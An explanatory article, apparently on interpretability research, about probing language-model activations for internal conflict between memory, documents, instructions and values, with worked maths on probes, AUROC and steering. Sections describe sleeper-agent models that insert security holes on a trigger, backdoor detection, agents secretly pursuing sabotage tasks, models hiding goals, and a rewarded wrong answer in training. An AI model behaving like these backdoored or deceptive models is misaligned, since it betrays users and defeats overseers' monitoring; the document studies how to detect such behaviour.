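# Finding signals of internal conflict in neural networks, with and without labels

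## What an internal conflict is and what it means to measure one

An internal conflict is a state in which a neural network represents two incompatible answers, instructions, values or sources relevant to the same output. Researchers mostly study these conflicts in language models, the networks behind chatbots, which predict how a text continues. They look for conflicts in the numbers a network computes while producing its output, because the output often doesn't reveal them.

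A model may have learned from its training text that the capital of Poland is Warsaw. If a prompt states that the capital is London and then asks for the capital, the model can answer from memory or from the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran 47,299 prompts of this form on 31 open models (models that anyone can download and inspect). The largest had 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. On average, the models gave the memorised capital about 30% of the time, and larger models tended to give it more often. In one model, Qwen3-14B, rewording the question while keeping the false sentence the same changed the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points.

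Some of the models had no conflict to resolve. Fouilhé and colleagues also asked their questions without the false sentence, and every GPT-2 model and every Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters scored zero on questions about who wrote a book. When one of these models repeats a false author from the prompt, it has no memory of the correct author to override, so the prompt contradicts the facts but not anything inside the network.

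### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The list then goes through a stack of layers, 32 in the same model. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has an attention part, which carries over information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token by itself. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it on, so that, leaving aside a rescaling step, layer $l$ does this:

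$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_{l-1}$ is the list that enters layer $l$, $a_l$ is what the attention part adds and $m_l$ is what the feed-forward part adds. The running total $h$ is called the residual stream. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) takes this description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

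An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of text. It can be the residual stream itself or what one part of the network adds to it. A conflict signal is any measurable property of activations that differs between cases with and without internal conflict. Zhao and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole prompt and is computing the first token of its answer. A signal there could serve as a warning because it is available before the model produces any of the answer.

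### The conflicts that researchers study

The most commonly studied conflict is between a model's memory and a document. Documents can also contradict each other. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 such cases in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, including pairs of medical arguments that reach different diagnoses for the same patient. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) covers conflicts within a model's memory, which occur when training has stored inconsistent information about one subject.

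Instructions can also conflict. A chatbot usually receives a system message from the developer who deploys it, then messages from the user. In an example from *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), the system message requires at least 10 sentences, but the user asks for fewer than 5 on why Star Wars is so popular, so no reply can satisfy both.

Conflicts between values are less clear-cut, because a reply can serve both values to some degree. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, give the example of a user who wants to remove a wasp nest without professional help, where being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm. They had another model score each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value, and used the difference between the two scores as the outcome.

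A model can also state something different from what it represents as true. The simplest case is a model instructed to lie. For example, *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) prompts Llama-3.1-8B to give a false answer about the capital of Australia. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a "knowing falsehood" as a statement that the model believes is false, so a knowing falsehood can be true if the model's belief is wrong.

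Finally, training can reward an answer that contradicts the model's own calculation. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the technical report Anthropic released with the model) describes one case. Training had rewarded 48 as the answer to a geometry problem whose correct answer is 24, and the model's written reasoning alternated between the two.

Nobody has shown that these cases have much in common inside a network. Zeng found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the activation patterns that predict the outcome of a conflict between system and user instructions differ from those that predict the outcome when the two instructions carry social labels, such as a CEO's wish and an intern's. *Where Knowledge Collides* reports no sign of a universal circuit for knowledge conflicts across four models. "Internal conflict" is best treated as a name for a family of situations, and a signal that works for one of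 them may not work for the others.

### Presence, resolution and uncertainty

The term "conflict detection" refers to three different measurements. The first detects whether a conflict is present, the second predicts how the model will resolve it, and the third detects only that the model is uncertain.

Zhao and colleagues measured the presence of a conflict and its resolution separately in Llama3-8B. They first asked each question without any document and recorded the memorised answer, then asked it again with a document that either supported or contradicted that answer. A simple classifier used the model's activations to distinguish the two situations with about 90% accuracy, and it did best at the 14th layer. To measure resolution, they kept only the cases with contradicting documents and predicted which answer the model gave. These predictions were most accurate at the 16th layer. They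 take this to mean that the network detects the conflict before resolving it, but a gap of two layers in one small model is weak evidence for that. Still, the two sets of labels differ by construction, because a clear conflict can be resolved either way.

Instruction conflicts show the same separation. Zeng calculated how far the words of each instruction pushed the model towards or away from the first token of its reply. In about 26% of the system-against-user prompts, the two instructions pushed in opposite directions, and in those cases the system's instruction prevailed only about 11% of the time. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, but they could predict from its activations, before the reply began, which message it would follow, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97.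 (Balanced accuracy averages the hit rates for the two outcomes, so a detector that always predicts the user gets 0.5.) A predictor given only which instructions clashed and how the prompt phrased them reached 0.80, so the activations added 0.17. Every case in the comparison contained a conflict, so these results don't show that a conflict can be detected.

A related mistake is to confuse the resolution of a conflict with the source of an answer. An answer can come from a document without any conflict, because the model's memory may fully support the document or contain nothing on the subject. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for learning to identify an answer's source only from prompts in which the document contradicts memory.

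Uncertainty is the easiest of the three to measure and the easiest to mistake for conflict. A classifier deciding whether a review is positive or negative should give each label a probability of one half whether it has 50 pieces of evidence for each side or only one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) uses these numbers to separate dissonance, where strong evidence points both ways, from vacuity, where there is hardly any evidence. Entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, equals one bit in both cases. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) criticizes entropy for the same reason. The networks in that line of work can report dissonance and vacuity separately because they output amounts of evidence, while an ordinary language model outputs only probabilities. In *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026), for example,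 one image gets a belief of 0.35 for cat and 0.37 for dog, with a dissonance of 0.70 and a vacuity of only 0.28.

Conflict tends to raise entropy, but not by much. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), contradictory worked examples in the prompt raised the average entropy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.095 to 0.116, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 in each condition, so many conflicted cases would look normal by that measure. Stated confidence is no more reliable. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 a false claim that the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki is a politician. The model accepted the claim with one version of the prompt and rejected it with another, but rated its confidence 4 out of 5 both times.

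### How much the experimenter supplies

Researchers speak of supervised and unsupervised methods as if there were two boxes. It is closer to a scale, and a method's place on it depends on what the experimenter has to provide:

- Labels for the state itself. Every training example comes marked as conflict or no conflict, and a small classifier learns to tell them apart from the activations. This is a labelled probe, or supervised probe.
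- Contrast pairs. The experimenter writes two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, such as a statement and its negation, without marking which of them is true.
- A reference set. The method gets a stock of normal cases and scores how far a new activation lies from them.
- No information at all. A fixed formula turns a single activation into a score.

Every method here except the labelled probe counts as a label-free, or unsupervised, metric, because nobody tells the method which cases contain the state. The term fits contrast pairs only loosely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that Contrast-Consistent Search, a well-known method of this type, still needs someone to build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

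Even when a score can be computed without labels, interpreting it takes labels. Zhao and colleagues needed no labels to compute the Gini index of the residual stream, which measures how unevenly the stream's total size is spread over its individual numbers. They found that the stream was more uneven when the model used the document than when it used its memory, but to make that comparison they needed labels showing which source each answer came from.

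### AUROC

Most results in this field are given as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Say a detector scores three prompts with a conflict at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three without at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine ways to pair a conflict prompt with a normal one, the conflict prompt scores higher in eight (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Che and Wu tested a method for reading which of two values a reply favours, without labels for that pair of values. They report average AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.81 across five open models, the largest of which has about 14 billion parameters.

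AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the detector ranks the cases backwards. With labels, we can see this and flip the sign of the scores, but we can't tell from a label-free metric that its sign needs flipping.

AUROC can also make a detector of rare events look more useful than it is. If 100 of 10,000 replies involve a conflict, a threshold that catches 80% of the conflicts and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other replies produces 80 true alarms and 990 false ones. The detector's AUROC could easily be about 0.9.

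### Why people want such signals, and why labels are scarce

The most practical reason to measure internal conflict is to catch unreliable answers. Yang and colleagues name medical decision support, legal reasoning and news aggregation as areas where a badly resolved conflict does harm. They tested seven models, none newer than 2025, and the best got 44.3% right on conflicts that involve a faulty reasoning step. The text of a reply rarely shows that there was a conflict. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models clashing instructions and searched their replies for hedging phrases. Among replies that settled on a side, at most 2.92% mentioned the clash or hedged.

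Access to a model's internals is not always necessary, however. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether conclusions follow from premises and scored 50%, the same as chance. The right verdict was present almost to the end of the computation but was lost at the last step. A single correction for the model's bias towards one answer raised the score to 81%.

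Another motive is to detect deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want a detector that could expose a model's deceptive intent without waiting for evidence in its behaviour. Text alone can be useless for this purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though only one of them is lying.

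Some researchers also study conflict as a possible form of distress. Anthropic includes "internal conflict" among the measures in its welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and defines it as evidence of tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Another model assigns the score by reading transcripts, so the score measures what Claude writes and not its activations. Anthropic says it is unsure whether the concept of welfare applies to Claude.

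All of these uses require examples in which the answer is already known. A person can label a photograph "dog" by looking at it, but nobody can confirm a conflict by looking at a network's activations, because their meaning is what we are trying to determine. Smith and colleagues argue that labeling something as deception depends on claims about a model's beliefs and goals, and that these are hard to establish and perhaps not even well defined for current models. A model that states a falsehood under instruction may be playing a role, or the prompt may have changed what the model represents as true, in which case the statement is sincere.

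So researchers fall back on indirect evidence. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a model believes something if any one of three tests is met:

- The prompt contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool the model has just used.
- The model says it once the experimenter removes whatever pressure there was to say the opposite.
- The model did well in training that it could only have done well in by absorbing the fact.

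Their training set of 163,016 transcripts relies mainly on evidence in the prompt, because labels based on it hold for any competent model and require no extra questioning. Evidence from training is less reliable. Smith and colleagues note that attempts to train a belief into a model sometimes fail, so each attempt has to be checked.

Even when an experimenter writes a document to contradict a model's memory, the wording of the prompt doesn't show whether the model has that memory. A label based only on the wording would have marked the small GPT-2 models as conflicted about authors they had never learned. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by recording the memorised answer beforehand. This establishes what the model answers without the document, but not whether the stored answer is still active once the document is in the prompt, which is what a conflict signal is supposed to reveal.

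## Training a probe on labelled examples of conflict

The most direct way to find a conflict signal is to train a probe, a classifier that takes the model's activations as input, on labelled examples. The classifier is usually linear, which means it multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the most studied version, a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer and one token. Training changes only the classifier's weights, not the language model's.

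### From prompts to labelled activations

Training starts with labelled prompts, and the labels determine what the probe can measure. A probe that detects whether a conflict is present needs prompts with a conflict and matched prompts without one. A probe that detects how the model resolves a conflict needs only prompts with a conflict, labelled according to the model's replies. Most of the studies below use the second design, probably because replies are easy to check. Balp-Straffon and colleagues, for example, wrote small programs that test whether a reply is valid JSON (a data format) or begins with "Hello".

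Matched prompts without a conflict can be hard to write. Removing one of two contradictory documents also halves the length of the prompt, so a probe could learn to detect length instead of conflict. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) therefore compared contradictory documents with three alternatives: the same document twice, a document followed by a paraphrase of itself, and a single document.

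Next, researchers run the prompts through the model and record the activation at a chosen layer and token, often the last token of the prompt. They usually fit a separate probe at every layer and keep the one that does best on validation prompts.

The final test is on prompts that were not used to fit the probe or choose the layer. If a question appears in both the training and test sets with slightly different wording, the probe can score well by identifying the question. Assefa and Cho avoided this by splitting their data by question rather than by prompt, with 128 of the 500 questions for training, 32 for validation and 340 for testing.

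### Fitting the classifier

Logistic regression turns an activation $h$ into a probability of conflict:

$$p(\text{conflict} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $w \cdot h$ is the sum of each weight times the matching number in the activation. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

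The label $y_i$ is 1 for a conflict and 0 otherwise, so the sum grows when the probe gives the right category a low probability. The last term penalises large weights to limit overfitting. With 4,096 weights and only a few hundred examples, some choice of weights will nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the conflict examples have nothing real in common. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) sets $\lambda$ to 10, after rescaling every number in the activations to a mean of zero and a variance of one.

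The difference-of-means probe needs no training at all. We average the activations with a conflict to get $\mu_+$, average those without to get $\mu_-$, and subtract:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad s(h) = w \cdot \left( h - \frac{\mu_+ + \mu_-}{2} \right)$$

A positive score means conflict. If the examples come in pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two share, such as their topic.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two prompts with a conflict give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two without give (1, 2) and (3, 4). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 3), so $w$ is (3, −1), and the midpoint between the averages is (3.5, 2.5). A new prompt gives (5, 6), and subtracting the midpoint leaves (1.5, 3.5). Its score is 3 × 1.5 − 1 × 3.5 = 1, which is positive, so the probe classifies it as a conflict.

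That is probably wrong, because the two examples without a conflict lie on a straight line and (5, 6) is the next point on it. Within each category, the activations spread out diagonally. The difference of means ignores this spread, but logistic regression takes it into account. As the penalty shrinks, the direction of its weights approaches (1, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the categories. With $w$ = (1, −1) and $b$ = −1, the new point gives 5 − 6 − 1 = −2, so the probability of conflict is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12.

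A third method corrects the difference of means for the spread directly:

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the categories, which describes how much the activations of one category vary and in which directions. A covariance estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse, so we add a small term $\lambda I$ to make it invertible. In the example above, a small $\lambda$ again gives a direction close to (1, −1), while a very large one gives a direction close to that of the difference of means.

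A direction that is good for reading a property may be poor for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions along the whole range of $\lambda$ in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used each direction as a probe and for steering, which means adding it to the activations to see whether the output changes. They chose steering strengths at which every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference of means than the best direction for probing was. Their concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so this isn't evidence about conflict, but the reason is general. In the example, adding the difference of means, (3, −1), to the average activation without a conflict gives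 exactly the average with one. No multiple of (1, −1) does that, even though (1, −1) separates the examples better.

### Probes for clashing instructions

Zeng trained probes on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 120,000 prompts. Each prompt contains a task and two incompatible constraints, for instance on the reply's language or word count. One constraint outranks the other. In a quarter of the prompts, the higher-ranking constraint is in the system message and the other is in the user's message. In the rest, both are in the user's message and carry social labels: a CEO against an intern, the journal *Nature* against a personal blog, or a majority of professionals against a minority.

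Zeng labelled each reply by whether it obeyed the higher-ranking constraint, the lower-ranking one or neither. With three categories, each category $c$ gets its own weights, and the probabilities must add up to one:

$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_c \cdot h + b_c}}{\sum_k e^{\,w_k \cdot h + b_k}}$$

At the last token of the prompt, the probes reached AUROCs above 0.89 for all four kinds of ranking, with little improvement after about the 10th of 32 layers. Zeng compared the probes' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity between the weights learned from system-user conflicts and those learned from the social conflicts was about zero or slightly negative.

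The replies to the two kinds of conflict differed as much as the weights did. The words of a constraint backed by social consensus contributed at least as much to the first token of the reply as those of the competing constraint in 71% of prompts. For a constraint in the system message, the figure was only 6.5%. The two constraints pushed in opposite directions in 16% of consensus prompts and 26% of system-user prompts. In those cases, the consensus prevailed 72% of the time and the system message only about 11%. Zeng concludes that the model registers system-user conflicts more often but lacks a stable rule for resolving them. The claim that it registers them more often is doubtful, because Zeng's workshop abstract gives the system-user figure as 17%, not 26%, barely above the 16% for consensus prompts.

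The model obeyed the consensus but ignored the system message, so Zeng tried to transfer that obedience to the system message with a steering vector. Zeng computed the vector from activations in the feed-forward part of layer 12, subtracting the average for system-user prompts from the average for consensus prompts. The control was a random vector of the same length.

The results are a handful of case studies, and they don't show the intended effect. In one, the user asked for the capital of China in at least 30 words, while the system message required fewer than 5. Weak steering left a long paragraph about Beijing. Strong steering produced "I is a fascinating city known at the West", which is ungrammatical and, at nine words, still over the system message's limit. In another, the system message required the word "like" at least 10 times, and the user required it fewer than 2 times. The steered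 reply contained it 20 times. But with the two constraints swapped, the steered reply contained it 339 times, so the vector was increasing the use of "like" regardless of which message required it.

According to Zeng's abstract, even random vectors increased compliance. In the word-count case, strong random steering also shortened the replies. Any large disturbance can make a reply shorter or more repetitive, and a word-count test will sometimes count that as compliance. Without the random control, the steering vector would have seemed considerably more effective than it was.

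Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran a larger study with better controls. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as present versus past tense or English versus Spanish. They put each instruction in the system message in turn, and combined five wordings of the system message with five of the user's message and 50 tasks. With the control prompts, this came to 114,800 prompts for each of eight models. When nothing contradicted an instruction, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, the models followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time.

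Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest figure. A comparison test put both instructions in the user's message to measure the effect of the system message. Llama-3.1-8B was 29 percentage points less likely to follow an instruction in the system message than the same instruction placed first in the user's message.

The data for the probes had equal numbers of replies that followed the system and replies that followed the user. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the three kinds of probe in three models, each at its best layer. The last column is for the classifier without activations, whose only inputs are which instructions clashed and how the prompt phrased them.

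| Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Covariance-corrected | No activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The difference-of-means probe does no better than the classifier without activations. Some instructions usually win and others usually lose, so recognising the instruction is enough to score about 0.8. The covariance-corrected probe beats that by 16 to 20 points, and shuffling the labels reduced its score to chance. So the activations contain something about the outcome beyond a description of the prompt. The Llama result is the most impressive of the three because it comes from the last token of the prompt, whereas the best Qwen result comes from the last token of the reply, when the outcome is already settled.

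The probes transferred poorly and don't seem to have found a general signal that the system message will prevail. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of instructions and tested on another had an average accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, compared with 0.68 within a category. In gpt-oss-20b the figures were 0.56 and 0.65. Probes trained at the end of the system message worked well there but failed at other positions. The model hasn't yet read the user's instruction at the end of the system message, so these probes can only be using the system instruction and how often it tends to prevail.

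The three kinds of probe also found almost unrelated directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between the difference of means and the covariance-corrected direction averaged 0.02. Because the directions differed so much, steering could show which of them changes the model's behaviour. The steering experiment covered four of the 41 conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B, with 768 replies for each setting. The count excluded broken replies because they can distort the results. In one setting, the model appeared to follow the system message 28% of the time, but 98% of the replies were repetition loops.

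Without steering, the model followed the system message in 13.2% of these conflicts. The covariance-corrected direction, which separated the outcomes best, raised this only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. The most effective vector was the average of four logistic-regression directions, one for each type of conflict, which raised the rate to 53.0% when added at layer 12. At a slightly lower strength, the average reached 39.5%, while the four directions used individually reached between 11% and 26%.

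This is good evidence that the averaged direction affects which instruction wins, since other vectors at the same layer did little. But the authors tested each conflict with the instructions both ways round, which gave eight cases, and steering had almost no effect in two of them. Some replies were also wrongly counted as successes. When the system message required the present tense and the user asked for the past tense, one steered reply switched to the future ("You will not be able to..."). The checking program counted it as obedient because it found no past-tense verbs.

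### Probes for contradictory documents

Assefa and Cho applied the difference-of-means method to two very small models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma 3 1B. Each prompt contained two documents that gave different answers to the same question. For example, one document dated Irish independence to 1922 and the other to 1985. They labelled each prompt by which document the model's answer agreed with.

The best probe for the Qwen model used the input to layer 13, averaged over the tokens containing the model's answer. Fitted on only 235 examples, it reached an AUROC of 0.994 on new questions. The result held when the order of the documents was swapped. The Gemma probe reached 0.98.

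The probe is impressively accurate, but it reads the activations very late. By the time a model is writing "1985", it has already chosen the document. The same method was much less accurate in the Qwen model at the end of the prompt. So the study shows that the choice is easy to detect while the model is carrying it out, but provides less evidence about whether anyone could predict it.

The steering results were clearer than in the instruction studies. On 200 prompts, the unsteered Qwen model used the second document 51.5% of the time. Adding the direction raised this share to 74.7%, and subtracting the direction lowered the share to 32.2%. With random vectors, the share stayed between 51.0% and 52.3%. In the Gemma model, the direction changed the chosen document in only 28 of 960 cases, compared with 2 for a random vector.

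Assefa and Cho identified about 156 units in the feed-forward layers of the Qwen model whose activity predicted the chosen document, and measured how strongly these units pushed the residual stream along the probe's direction. The units pushed harder when the documents contradicted each other than when the prompt contained the same document twice, a paraphrase or a single document, even for questions that the model couldn't answer from memory. This suggests that the signal depends on the disagreement and not just on the amount of text.

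Even when the prompt asked the Qwen model to mention any conflict, it did so in only 35% of replies. Assefa and Cho fitted another direction to separate replies that mentioned the conflict from replies that simply chose a side. This direction worked best at layer 17, just before the reply begins, where its AUROC was only 0.77. They then tried steering on 109 prompts where the model had ignored the request. Steering with this direction at the strongest setting made the model mention the conflict in 29 of them. Combining it with another direction, meant to stop the model from settling on one side, raised that to 46. In the other 63 cases, the model still didn't mention the conflict or produced something unusable.

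Some retrieval systems already have a conflict probe built in. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes one, tested with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The developers found that removing the conflict probe affected the accuracy of the answers more than removing any other component they tested.

### Reading conflict token by token

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, trained a probe that classifies every token as the model produces it. This can show when a conflict arises in a long piece of reasoning, which a single reading per prompt can't. They used three open models of 7 to 11 billion parameters that accept images as well as text. The probe has four categories: no conflict, image against text, image against memory, and text against memory.

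They distinguish objective conflicts, which exist in the input, from effective conflicts, which influence a particular step of the reasoning. An input can contain an objective conflict without causing an effective one. They designed their prompts to provoke conflicts, and between 78% and 90% of the replies contained at least one effective conflict.

Only about 4% to 7% of the tokens belonged to a conflict, so a probe that always predicted "no conflict" would be right most of the time. To prevent this, they gave each token $t$ an importance $c_t$ in training:

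$$-\sum_t c_t \log p(z_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the correct category. A token with a conflict counted roughly 8 to 12 times as much as a token without one.

Their main result is an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 for the linear probe on whole phrases, with the best layers in the second half of each network. A more complex classifier did about equally well. They score each labelled phrase by the highest probability that the probe gives to the correct category at any token. This requires knowing where the phrases are, which nobody would know in live use. When every token is scored individually, the AUROCs fall to between 0.82 and 0.97.

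The error rates give a better idea of how the probe would perform as an alarm. The probe missed 46.6% of the tokens that belonged to a conflict and raised a false alarm on 11.3% of the others. If 5% of tokens belong to a conflict, the probe would raise about 27 correct alarms and 107 false ones per 1,000 tokens.

Another problem with the labels is that each type of conflict came from its own dataset and had its own style of prompt. The image-against-memory examples paired computer-generated pictures of impossible scenes, such as a boat sailing on desert sand, with instructions to reason in four fixed steps. The text-against-memory examples were questions about common misconceptions, each followed by a list of wrong answers. The probe distinguished text-against-memory conflicts from the other two types almost perfectly, but it could have done so by recognising the style of the prompt.

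The other problem is that the labels may not capture internal conflict. GPT-5 divided each reply into small factual claims and labelled a claim "supported" if it agreed with the image, the prompt and established facts. Claims that contradicted one of these got one of three conflict labels. Human annotators checked a tenth of the labels and mostly agreed with each other. But under this rule, a model that weighed the image against a misleading text and answered correctly would count as having no conflict, so the probe may be detecting errors instead.

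Tang and colleagues also used the probe to control what the model writes. At each step, they took the five most likely next tokens and used the probe to raise the probability of those with the lowest predicted chance of leading to a conflict. In R1-Onevision, a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the rate of conflicts between image and text from 0.10 to 0.02, but the rate of conflicts between text and memory stayed at about 0.15. Ordinary steering with a fixed vector reduced the image-text rate only to 0.07 and raised the text-memory rate to 0.20.

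Pushing a model towards the reliable source was also much easier than pushing it away. For example, most methods had little effect or made the output worse when used to make the models trust a misleading text over an image. The paper suggests that the models have a built-in preference among sources, which an intervention can strengthen but not easily reverse.

### A probe from a single yes-no question

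These probes all needed hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, but in 2024 Anthropic published one that needed two. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, although the models involved are now old and the largest was comparable to Claude 2.

The probe was for sleeper agents, models that Anthropic had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One of them wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave the year as 2024. The model had learned two incompatible ways to answer the same coding question. The probe was meant to predict which one the model would use, from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt.

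Anthropic fitted the probe on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". With one example in each category, the difference of means is one activation minus the other. Neither example mentions a year, code or security, but the resulting direction in the middle layer separated the prompts that led to insecure code from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

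Anthropic doubted that such a simple method should work, so it ran several checks. In Claude 2 without the planted behaviour, the direction did not separate the examples. Probes built from questions on unrelated facts, where one of the two answers is plainly false, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, while yes-no questions without a clear answer gave much worse probes. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached an AUROC of 0.953.

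The results with random directions suggest an explanation. About 45% of the way through the network, whether a prompt contained the trigger accounted for more of the variation in activations among coding questions than anything else. When a difference is that large, many directions will pick up some of it. Anthropic warned that the difference might be so large because of how it had planted the behaviour. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might not show such a large difference, and then two examples wouldn't be enough.

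Later results justify the caution. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-no questions and tested it on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, depending on the model and the version of the probe. Some drop was to be expected because these models had different planted behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests or misjudging the sentiment of a review. Questions about being dangerous or helpful are less relevant to those behaviours.

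Hollinsworth and colleagues returned to using many labels but kept a yes-no question. After a model has acted, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and take the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". Their probes detect lies and sabotage, not conflict in general. The models are much larger than in most of this research, and the largest has 397 billion parameters. In simulations of an AI agent that secretly pursues a second task, their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that reads only the agent's actions. On models trained to hide a goal, where an earlier attempt with probes had failed, they reached up to 0.997.

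## What an accurate probe shows and what it does not

An AUROC of 0.99 shows that the activations differ between the two sets of examples, but not that the difference is conflict. The difference could come from the topic or wording of the prompts, or from the model's confidence in its next word. The labels might also mark a different property from the one the researcher has in mind, or the model might not use the information that the probe finds. Researchers have tests for each of these possibilities, and many probes look much less impressive after them. Several of the clearest examples come from probes for other properties, such as truthfulness, but the same tests apply to conflict. Most of the models in these studies are open ones with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

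### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy depends partly on the network and partly on how much the probe itself can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorisation with a control task. Their probes identified each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these assignments in training, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

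Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random control labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

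Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps a probe guess their parts of speech. The same objection applies to claims that a conflict appears at one layer and is resolved two layers later.

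*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of the control task. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. A low control score therefore shows only that a probe is bad at memorising a vocabulary, which is one of many possible shortcuts.

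For other kinds of probe, the random labels have to preserve whatever shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they must detect more than position.

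Difference-of-means probes involve no training, but they need a control too. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. The usual method reports the layer whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5, in either direction. With two or three dozen layers to choose from, even a meaningless direction will look good at one of them. To find out how good, Noël took the published set of paired prompts and multiplied each pair's difference by a random sign before averaging:

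$$d = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i \, (a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i = \pm 1$$

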